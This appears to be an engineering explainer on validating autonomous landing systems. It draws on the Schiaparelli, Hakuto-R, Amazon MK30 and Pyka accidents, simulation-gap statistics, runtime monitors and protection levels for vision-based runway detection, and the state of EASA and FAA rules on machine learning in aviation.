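Schiaparelli was a test lander that reached Mars on 19 October 2016 and crashed. The European Space Agency (ESA) appointed a board to find the root cause and the consequences for its next Mars mission, as ESA's *ExoMars 2016* (2017) explains. The board's chairman, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, reconstructs the descent from the data that the lander sent back:

1. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung beneath it faster than its gyroscopes could measure. The sensor unit raised a flag to signal that it had reached its limit.
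2. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the limiting rate. In fact it was swinging to and fro about 2.5 times a second. The calculated attitude ended up wrong by about 165°, as if the lander were almost upside down.
3. The swinging died away, and the radar began to measure the distance to the ground correctly. To get the altitude, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the lander's calculated angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a distance of 4 km became an altitude of about −3.9 km.
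4. The radar and the gyroscopes disagreed for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar readings anyway, because the lander could not land without them. It had no check on the attitude, and none on whether the altitude was plausible.
5. Since the calculated altitude was below ground, the software released the parachute, fired the thrusters and shut them off again after 3 seconds. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned time as 30 seconds. The lander fell from 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 150 m/s.

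The team had relied on Monte Carlo runs of a single simulator, the only tool that covered the whole descent. Its parachute model left out the rapid changes in the canopy's open area that occur at supersonic speeds. The board concluded that these changes by themselves could explain the fast swinging.

The team's information about the sensor was also wrong. They believed that the flag stayed up for 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured this when the unit was delivered or tested it afterwards. At an illustrative rate of 150° per second, a 15-millisecond flag would add about 2° to the calculated attitude, while adding 165° would take 1.1 seconds. The board thinks the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds.

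If the simulated sensor used the 15 milliseconds, rerunning the simulations with only one of the two models corrected could have missed the danger. With a realistic parachute, the simulated gyroscopes would have reached their limit, but the lander would still have touched down safely. With a realistic flag but the old parachute, the simulation would seldom have raised the flag.

Some simulation runs before the flight had reached more than 150° per second, but nobody examined what the system would do in a worse case. The control software behaved as designed. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* reports that when engineers fed the erroneous sensor data into a computer simulation of the software, they reproduced the false altitude and everything that followed.

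### A cliff on the way to the landing site

Hakuto-R Mission 1, a lander operated by the Japanese company ispace, crashed on the Moon on 25 April 2023. On its way to the landing site, it passed over a crater rim, where the ground dropped by about 3 km. According to ispace, the measured altitude rose sharply and differed from the altitude the software expected by more than the designers had allowed for. The software treated the sensor as faulty and, according to a company statement quoted by Digital Trends, rejected its altitude readings from then on.

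The readings had been right. SpaceNews reports that the calculated altitude reached zero while the lander was still 5 km up. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

The gap arose because ispace changed the landing site after testing extensively for an earlier one on a plain. SpacePolicyOnline's *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error* quotes the company's admission that the simulations "did not adequately incorporate the lunar environment on the navigation route". The sources disagree about when the site changed. SpacePolicyOnline dates the decision to February 2021, 22 months before launch. According to Moon Monday, the company's chief technology officer said that ispace chose the site only a month before launch, and that this was why the simulations, which use real terrain data, had missed the problem. The later date makes the omission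 easier to understand, but flying a lander over unsimulated terrain was a large risk in either case.

Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R both compared a distance sensor's reading with a calculated value, and their designers had prepared for a faulty sensor but not for an error in the calculated value. When the two disagreed, Schiaparelli's software kept using the sensor and Hakuto-R's discarded it, and both landers crashed. A simulator in which only sensor faults cause such disagreements will overstate how reliable either rule is, however many faults the engineers simulate.

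### Delivery drones that switched off in the air

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone flies and lands autonomously. On 16 December 2024, two of them returned to a landing pad at the company's test range in Oregon, four minutes apart. The first cut the power to its propellers at 217 feet (66 m) and the second at 183 feet (56 m). Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article based on documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that the software registered a landing because of false readings from the lidar, which measures height with laser pulses. A software update had made the lidar more prone to false readings in rain and, according to DroneDJ (2025), had increased its sensitivity.

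Sources disagree about whether it rained. Claims Journal describes a light rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The probable cause, as copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, mentions only "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". If rain was responsible, a simulator could have predicted the crashes only with an accurate model of how rain affects the updated lidar. If the day was dry, the fault may have been present in ordinary weather, and almost any realistic test of the update could have exposed it.

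We know more about the kind of gap this was than about the weather. Amazon had changed the software, so earlier results no longer applied. Because it was still testing the update, it found the fault over its own test range, where it lost two drones.

The hardware had changed as well. The previous model had two switches underneath that closed when it touched the ground, and its software registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed, according to an unnamed source in Claims Journal. The MK30 has no such switches. Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented the crashes. But a safe record with the old sensors could not have shown that the new arrangement was safe.

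The timing also suggests a shared cause. Failures caused by a condition that the simulations left out tend to cluster, because aircraft with the same software meet the same condition in the same place.

Amazon found another gap without an accident. It had expected more dust in Phoenix than in Texas and designed the drone for it, but Amazon reported that flights there showed dust could still disturb an altitude sensor. The engineers had considered dust but underestimated its effect. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that the company then evaluated its improvements in more than 5,000 test flights. If none of 5,000 flights had a false altitude reading, that would bound the probability of one at 0.06%, but only for the mixture of dust, rain and clear air in those flights.

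### A tree missing from the plan

On 17 March 2026, an unmanned Pyka Pelican Cargo aircraft was landing itself at a test site in West Virginia when it hit a tree, then a power line, then the ground. The weather was calm and clear. NTSB Reports' *March 17, 2026 · Pyka Pelican Cargo · N136ZP* (2026), an independent copy of the investigators' text, traces the collision to the obstacle heights in the flight plan.

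Pyka's staff had measured the treetops at 46 feet (14 m) above the runway, but the trees stood on lower ground. The planning software treated the 46 feet as the trees' height above that lower ground, so it placed their tops too low. The staff had also missed one tree about 15 feet taller than the others. They had first flown several passes to check the clearance and posted an observer beside the tallest obstacle on the approach.

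The investigators do not discuss simulation. If Pyka had simulated the landing with the same list of obstacles, the simulated trees would also have been too short, and the approach would have looked clear. Simulated gusts and sensor errors might have brought the aircraft lower on some runs, but none would have included the missing tree. The aircraft had no sensor that could detect obstacles, so nothing on board could correct the plan.

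### Why more rollouts would not have helped

A condition that the simulator leaves out has a density p(x) of zero in the integral for f, so no number of rollouts will include it. A wrong sensor model instead causes errors in I(x), the pass/fail result. The simulator draws the right conditions but records success for some landings that would be crashes in reality. Extra rollouts repeat this error, so they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

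Accelerated methods are also limited to failures that the simulator can produce. Importance sampling can draw more extreme values for any input, but Schiaparelli's simulator had no input for the canopy's changing area. Subset simulation moves step by step towards failures already possible in the simulator. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures using only the disturbances that an engineer has defined.

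A search can do better when the simulator includes a condition but over too small a range, provided that the engineers let the search go beyond the operating distribution. Inputs with their extremes cut off, as in "Simulations that make failures more frequent", are a simple example. Tolker-Nielsen considers it likely that Schiaparelli's parachute line was at more than 8° or 9° to the lander's axis when the canopy filled, enough to push the gyroscopes past their limit. A search over larger angles could have revealed this risk. But the simulated landing would probably still have been safe, because the simulated flag cleared in 15 milliseconds.

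Testing for a gap in the simulations takes very little computing once someone has identified it. One simulated landing over the new route's terrain would probably have exposed Hakuto-R's fault, and one bench test of Schiaparelli's sensor unit would have shown how long the flag lasted.

The Schiaparelli board recommended a worst-case analysis alongside Monte Carlo runs. Engineers would vary each influential quantity separately to measure its effect, find the worst value expected in flight, and then simulate the descent from those worst conditions. The hardest step would be looking for influences they had not yet identified, and the board gave no procedure for this beyond "a critical analysis".

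### The arithmetic of model error

Suppose a fraction e of real landings meets a condition that the simulator lacks. Write f_s for the simulated failure probability and f_o for the failure probability in the missing condition. If the simulator is accurate for all other landings, the real failure probability is

$$f=(1-e)\,f_s+e\,f_o\;\le\;f_s+e$$

With f_s = 10⁻⁶ and e = 10⁻⁴, f can be as high as 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, about a hundred times the simulated value. Reducing f_s to 10⁻⁹ would require a much better controller, and a thousand times as many rollouts to demonstrate it, but would lower the upper limit on f only to 1.00 × 10⁻⁴. A simulated rate of 10⁻⁶ is therefore little evidence that f is that low, unless e is comparably small or there is evidence that the controller copes with conditions nobody simulated.

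Suppose the failure probability must be at most 10⁻⁶ per landing, and the engineers allot half of that to failures that the simulator can show. Demonstrating that half at 95% confidence takes 6 million simulated landings without a failure. If e, the probability of meeting conditions that the designers left out, is 10⁻⁴, then f_o, the probability of failure in those conditions, can be at most 0.5%. The controller would have to land safely in at least 99.5% of such encounters, and the Hakuto-R and Schiaparelli accidents give little reason to assume that it would.

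The value of e also depends on the place and the vehicle. A 3 km cliff might be uncommon on possible routes across the Moon, but every landing on the route ispace chose would have crossed one. For that mission e was therefore 1, and f was presumably close to 1 however well the lander had done over the plain. For a wrong sensor model, e is the share of landings in which the error matters. For Schiaparelli, e was not small, since the board judged that swings fast enough to exceed the gyroscopes' limit "were to be expected".

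Engineers can learn about e from landings that end well. If 10,000 independent landings all stay within the conditions that the simulator covers, e is below 3 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, but only for the quantities that the aircraft records. When surprises do occur, engineers can estimate the chance that the next landing brings a new kind by using a formula by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of landings. With two such kinds in 5,000 landings, the chance is about 0.04%. This estimate assumes that somebody notices each surprise and that landings are independent. Clusters like the one in Oregon make independence doubtful. Both methods need millions of landings to produce bounds or estimates near 10⁻⁶.

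### How much four accidents can support

The four accidents can't give a failure rate without a count of similar landings that went well. (The Falcon 9 record in "What records of real landings add" includes a rough count.) They also don't show which kind of gap is most common, because investigators examine crashes, and crashes with an interesting cause attract the most attention.

Successful landings can hide the same gaps. Tolker-Nielsen remarks that if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds and Schiaparelli had landed, the other root causes of the crash would probably never have been found. Engineers might then have reused the inadequate parachute model for the next lander, trusting it because the landing had succeeded. Nobody knows how many vehicles have landed safely with errors of this kind.

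Gaps in a simulation are easier to see after an accident. NASA ran its simulations of Schiaparelli's parachute, many of which exceeded the gyroscopes' limit, after the crash, when everybody knew where to look. A fair test is whether the information was available earlier. For the parachute, it was available, because NASA engineers had published a paper on the relevant models in 2013, three years before the launch. ispace had the terrain data, and Pyka could have measured the trees from the right level. For the MK30, it is harder to tell what was available while the accounts disagree about the rain.

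Some of the explanations also come from companies with a commercial interest in how an accident looks. ispace is frank about its own software, but outsiders can't easily check its account against the flight data.

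## Combining tests and in-flight monitoring in one safety argument

None of the methods described so far can establish an f of 10⁻⁶ for a real aircraft by itself, but engineers can divide the requirement into parts and look for different evidence for each. Some of that evidence can come from a monitor, a program that checks during the approach whether the sensor readings make sense and triggers a go-around if they don't.

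### Testing by condition

Suppose the conditions C₁, C₂ and so on don't overlap and together cover every landing. If fⱼ is the failure probability of a landing in condition Cⱼ, then

$$f = P(C_1)\,f_1 + P(C_2)\,f_2 + \cdots$$

If strong gusts occur in one landing in 1,000, and the controller fails in at most one in 1,000 of those landings, they contribute at most 10⁻⁶ to f. About 3,000 rollouts in strong gusts, all without a failure, are enough to show that the controller meets this limit at 95% confidence. Showing the same 10⁻⁶ bound for the other 99.9% of landings still takes about 3 million rollouts without a failure, or another argument.

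Three million random rollouts would include about 3,000 with strong gusts, so testing strong gusts separately saves no rollouts if random testing must also cover ordinary landings. It reduces the total when a method that needs fewer rollouts can cover the ordinary landings. Subset simulation suits failures that build up gradually, as failures in ordinary weather often do, and it can reach failure probabilities of 10⁻⁶ with six levels of 500 rollouts.

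Rarer conditions need fewer tests. If extreme gusts occur once in 100,000 landings, the controller can fail in a tenth of them and still meet the limit on the average failure rate. About 30 simulated landings in such gusts without a failure are enough evidence that it fails no more often than that. This covers only the average, and EASA's separate limits for adverse conditions still apply.

The split assumes that the engineers know how often strong gusts occur. If the true figure is one landing in 300, the gusts contribute more than three times as much to f. Engineers can estimate the frequency to within 10% from weather records covering 100,000 landings, since about 100 of those would have strong gusts. The simulated gusts must also be as varied as real strong gusts. A test in which every gust is barely strong enough to count would provide little information about the worst ones. The list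 of conditions must also be complete, and the accidents in the previous section show that this is hard to guarantee.

### Checking the runway's corners

A camera can guide an aircraft to a runway that has no landing beams, or back up satellite navigation. But a neural network that marks the runway's corners, like the detector Moss and colleagues tested, will sometimes be wrong, so the aircraft needs a way to detect the network's errors.

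Satellite navigation has long had a suitable check, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and the time. With a fifth, it can test whether all the measured distances fit a single position. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted this to runway corners:

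1. The network predicts where each of the four corners lies in the image, with a standard deviation for each coordinate.
2. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that fit the corners best.
3. It calculates where the corners would appear from there and subtracts the network's predictions.
4. It divides each difference by its standard deviation and adds up the squares, with a correction for having fitted the position to the same data. If the sum is too large, it rejects the image.

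Four corners provide eight coordinates, and position and orientation take up six of them, which leaves two spare numbers for the check. If the errors follow the predicted normal distributions, the sum exceeds 23 in one image in 100,000.

Valentin and colleagues used 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. To test the check, they imitated a mistake a network can make by placing the far end of the runway 184 m from its true position. The sums for these faulty cases were clearly separate from those for normal cases.

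That is a single large artificial fault. Valentin and colleagues point out that the check cannot detect perfectly correlated errors, because the corners still fit together. For example, if a network picked out a parallel runway of the same size, the four corners would be consistent but the position would be wrong by the distance between the runways. According to *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), the image collection that Valentin and colleagues used contained only airports with a single runway, whereas airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic.

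A network's estimate of its uncertainty cannot replace such a check. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) added uncertainty estimates to a runway detector at Airbus. On images like those in training, the estimates matched the actual errors well, though less so once converted into a position in space. The detector failed on several images of Charlotte airport in fog, and its estimated uncertainty did not consistently rise.

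Repeating a doubtful observation doesn't make it more reliable. *Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (Sajjadi, Panerati and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that starts with a belief of 0.5 that a site is safe and updates it ten times a second, with a threshold of 0.75. If a persistent camera error made every image of an unsafe site look twice as likely to come from a safe site as from an unsafe one, the belief would pass 0.75 after two images, or a fifth of a second. The update treats the two images as independent evidence, but both contain the same error.

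### Protection levels

Passing the check doesn't show how large the error in the aircraft's estimated position might be, so satellite navigation also uses a protection level. This is a bound on the error that must hold with a stated probability even if the check has missed a fault. The aircraft compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error the operation can tolerate. When the protection level is above the limit, the aircraft has to rely on other instruments.

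Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, derived protection levels for runway images. They allow a probability of 10⁻⁵ that the error exceeds the bound, half of it for ordinary noise and half for undetected faults. They assume that each corner is faulty in one image in 10,000, independently of the others, so about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of images contain a faulty corner. The check may then miss at most

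$$\frac{5\times10^{-6}}{4\times10^{-4}} = 1.25\%$$

of these faults. For each corner, they look for the error that shifts the position most while disturbing the check least, and make it just large enough for the check to miss it 1.25% of the time. The largest position error that results, plus a margin for noise, is the protection level.

They calculated the bounds for a simulated camera and a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide. From 1 km away, the bound on position along the runway was over 400 m using only the runway's four corners, but below 26 m using 30 points along its edges. From 2 km, the bounds on sideways position and height were between 24 and 52 m, too large to be useful when the runway's edges are 25 m from the centreline. When other instruments supplied the aircraft's orientation, the bounds fell to about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m in height.

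The fault rate of 10⁻⁴ is an assumption. Satellite operators have long records of faults, but there is no comparable record for neural networks that locate runway corners, and Beyer Bruvik and colleagues leave measuring the rate to future work. If each corner were faulty in one image in 1,000, undetected single faults could break the bound with a probability of up to 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the total allowance. Two faulty corners in one image, which the check can't handle when it has only four corners to work with, would add about 6 × 10⁻⁶. That figure assumes faults are independent, but fog can spoil all four corners at once.

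Protection levels also depend on the tails of the error distribution. The noise margin here is about 4.6 standard deviations, which normally distributed errors exceed once in 200,000 images. Errors following a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the same variance would exceed it once in 500 images. Klushyn and colleagues found that a Student t fitted their network's errors on photographs of people better than a normal distribution did. The normal distribution fitted well on runway images, but they checked coverage only from the 1% to the 99% level, and a bound at 10⁻⁵ depends on errors a thousand times rarer than that check covers.

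### Multiplying the fault rate by the missed-detection rate

An undetected fault requires both a fault and a monitor that misses it:

$$P(\text{undetected fault}) = P(\text{fault})\times P(\text{missed}\mid\text{fault})$$

If faults occur at a rate of 10⁻³ per landing and the monitor misses 10⁻³ of them, the rate of undetected faults is 10⁻⁶ per landing. About 3,000 landings without a fault bound the fault rate at 10⁻³, and about 3,000 faults without a miss bound the missed-detection rate at the same level. These 6,000 tests seem to replace the 3 million landings needed to bound the rate of undetected faults directly.

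But 3,000 natural faults would take 3 million landings to appear. Engineers therefore create faults artificially, and the product is valid only if the monitor detects real faults as reliably as artificial ones. Suppose 1% of real faults shift all four corners together and the monitor misses every one. The missed-detection rate is then at least 10⁻² and the product at least 10⁻⁵, even if the monitor has caught 3,000 artificial faults of other kinds. (The rule doesn't require faults and misses to be independent, since the second factor is measured on landings that have a fault. It does require the right mixture of faults, including those in fog if fog causes many of them.)

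A detected fault can still lead to an accident, because a go-around carries its own risk, especially close to the ground. If 5% of approaches ended in a go-around, the most that *AC 120-28D* allows below 500 feet, and each go-around had an accident probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, go-arounds alone would use up the entire 10⁻⁶. A more sensitive monitor misses fewer faults but triggers more go-arounds, so beyond some point added sensitivity makes the aircraft less safe. A planetary lander under its parachute can't go around, so its monitor helps only if the lander has another sensor to switch to.

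A complete budget for an f of 10⁻⁶ might give each of five sources 2 × 10⁻⁷. The frequencies here are invented:

| Source of failure | How often it arises | Failures permitted when it does | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary landings | Almost always | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Repeated subset simulation |
| Strong gusts | 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 15,000 clean rollouts in gusts |
| Vision faults | 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed | 15,000 realistic faults, all detected |
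| Go-arounds | 1 in 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 150,000 clean simulated go-arounds |
| Conditions missing from the simulator | Unknown | Unknown | Flight tests and service records |

The sources are allowed to overlap, because counting a failure twice only overstates f. But if each of the first four bounds holds with 95% confidence, all four together are only guaranteed to hold with at least 80% confidence. Raising that to 95% takes nearly 50% more clean tests. The last row has no figures because tests in a simulator cannot measure that simulator's own model error.

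### A programme in five stages

Cheap tests should come first, so that a bad controller fails before anyone has to fly it. For a target of 10⁻⁶, the programme could look like this:

| Stage | Result that stops the programme | Uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 random rollouts | One failure | f may be as high as 10⁻⁴, and rare conditions may not have come up |
| Failure search | A design fault, or failures too probable for the budget | The search may have missed other failure regions |
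| Accelerated estimation | An upper limit above the budget, or repeated runs that disagree | The simulator and its operating distribution may be wrong |
| Flight tests | Landings that fall outside the simulator's predictions too often | The tests say little about tails and rare weather |
| Limited service with monitoring | A missed fault, or a condition that nobody simulated | The monitor has met few real faults, in few places |

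One failure is enough to stop the first stage because a controller with an f of 10⁻⁶ would have only a 3% chance of failing in 30,000 rollouts. The search needs a different rule because it will always find a failure if it can make the gusts strong enough. Engineers therefore have to estimate how probable the failing conditions are, for instance with a map from Bayesian safety validation. A plain design fault, such as a sign error, should stop the programme however improbable the failure looks.

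The engineers can start some of the accelerated runs from failures the search found. If the ordinary runs never reach one of those failure regions, the estimate from the ordinary runs leaves it out.

Flight tests are too few to bound f usefully, but they can test the simulator. Before each flight, the engineers write down the range in which the touchdown point should lie with 95% probability, according to the simulator. If the simulator is accurate, about five landings in 100 should fall outside this range, and ten or more would do so in less than 3% of 100-landing test programmes, so ten is a reasonable point to stop.

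Small errors would usually go undetected. If the real spread were 10% wider than the simulated one, ten or more landings would fall outside the range in only about one programme in five. In the earlier crosswind example, an error of that size in the wind model made f nearly nine times as high.

For a vision network, engineers can compare several simulators before they fly. Bougacha and colleagues generated about 110,000 landing images with five tools and found that the tools could place the same coordinates in slightly different positions. An offset of a few metres at a runway corner made a label unusable, so they had to calibrate each tool separately. All the images show optimal weather, so agreement between the five tools would not be evidence about fog.

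Limited service could mean cargo flights to a few airports in fair weather, with a pilot on board. With a fault rate of 10⁻³, 10,000 landings would include about ten faults. A monitor with a missed-detection rate of 10⁻³ would have only a 1% chance of missing any of them, so one miss is reason enough to stop. Even if the monitor detects all ten, the 95% upper bound on its missed-detection rate is 26%. Clean landings in service can raise an assessor's confidence through conservative Bayesian inference, but the size of the increase depends mostly on the confidence earned in the earlier stages.

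Whenever the engineers change the controller after a stop, they have to return to the first stage. Having to go back will tempt them to explain a failure away, so they should write down the stopping rules before they start.

### What aviation authorities accept

As of autumn 2026, neither Europe nor the United States appears to have finished a general process for approving machine learning in aircraft. Europe has published the most detailed proposals. EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI, from Level 0, which processes information without any link to decisions, to Level 3, which operates with little or no human intervention in real time. Its guidance for Levels 1 and 2, in which the system assists people or works under their oversight, dates from March 2024.

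In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each field of aviation. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a draft of its next guidance, which discusses reinforcement learning and Level 3.

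A runway detector that assists a pilot therefore fits the 2025 proposal much better than a controller like those Jiang and Yang trained by reinforcement learning. Such a controller would presumably reach Level 3 if it landed without human supervision. For any of these systems, EASA expects evidence that it works within a declared range of conditions, that its training data represent those conditions, and that somebody will monitor its performance in service. The agency also insists that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Its September 2026 summary gives no number of tests or confidence level that would be enough.

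In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles rather than a standard that an applicant can meet. Both authorities may come to rely on a joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation. Their committee has worked on machine learning since 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a statement of concerns, analyses why existing standards can't be reliably used for AI. SAE International's 2024 taxonomy, which has the same main title, explicitly offers no guidance or safety objectives.

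The standard that would provide them, ED-324/ARP6983, went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from the same month give a target publication date of June 2026, while EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives 31 December 2026. There is no sign yet of a published version. Until the standard is published, a developer seeking approval for a learned landing system will probably have to negotiate with the authority over what counts as enough evidence.
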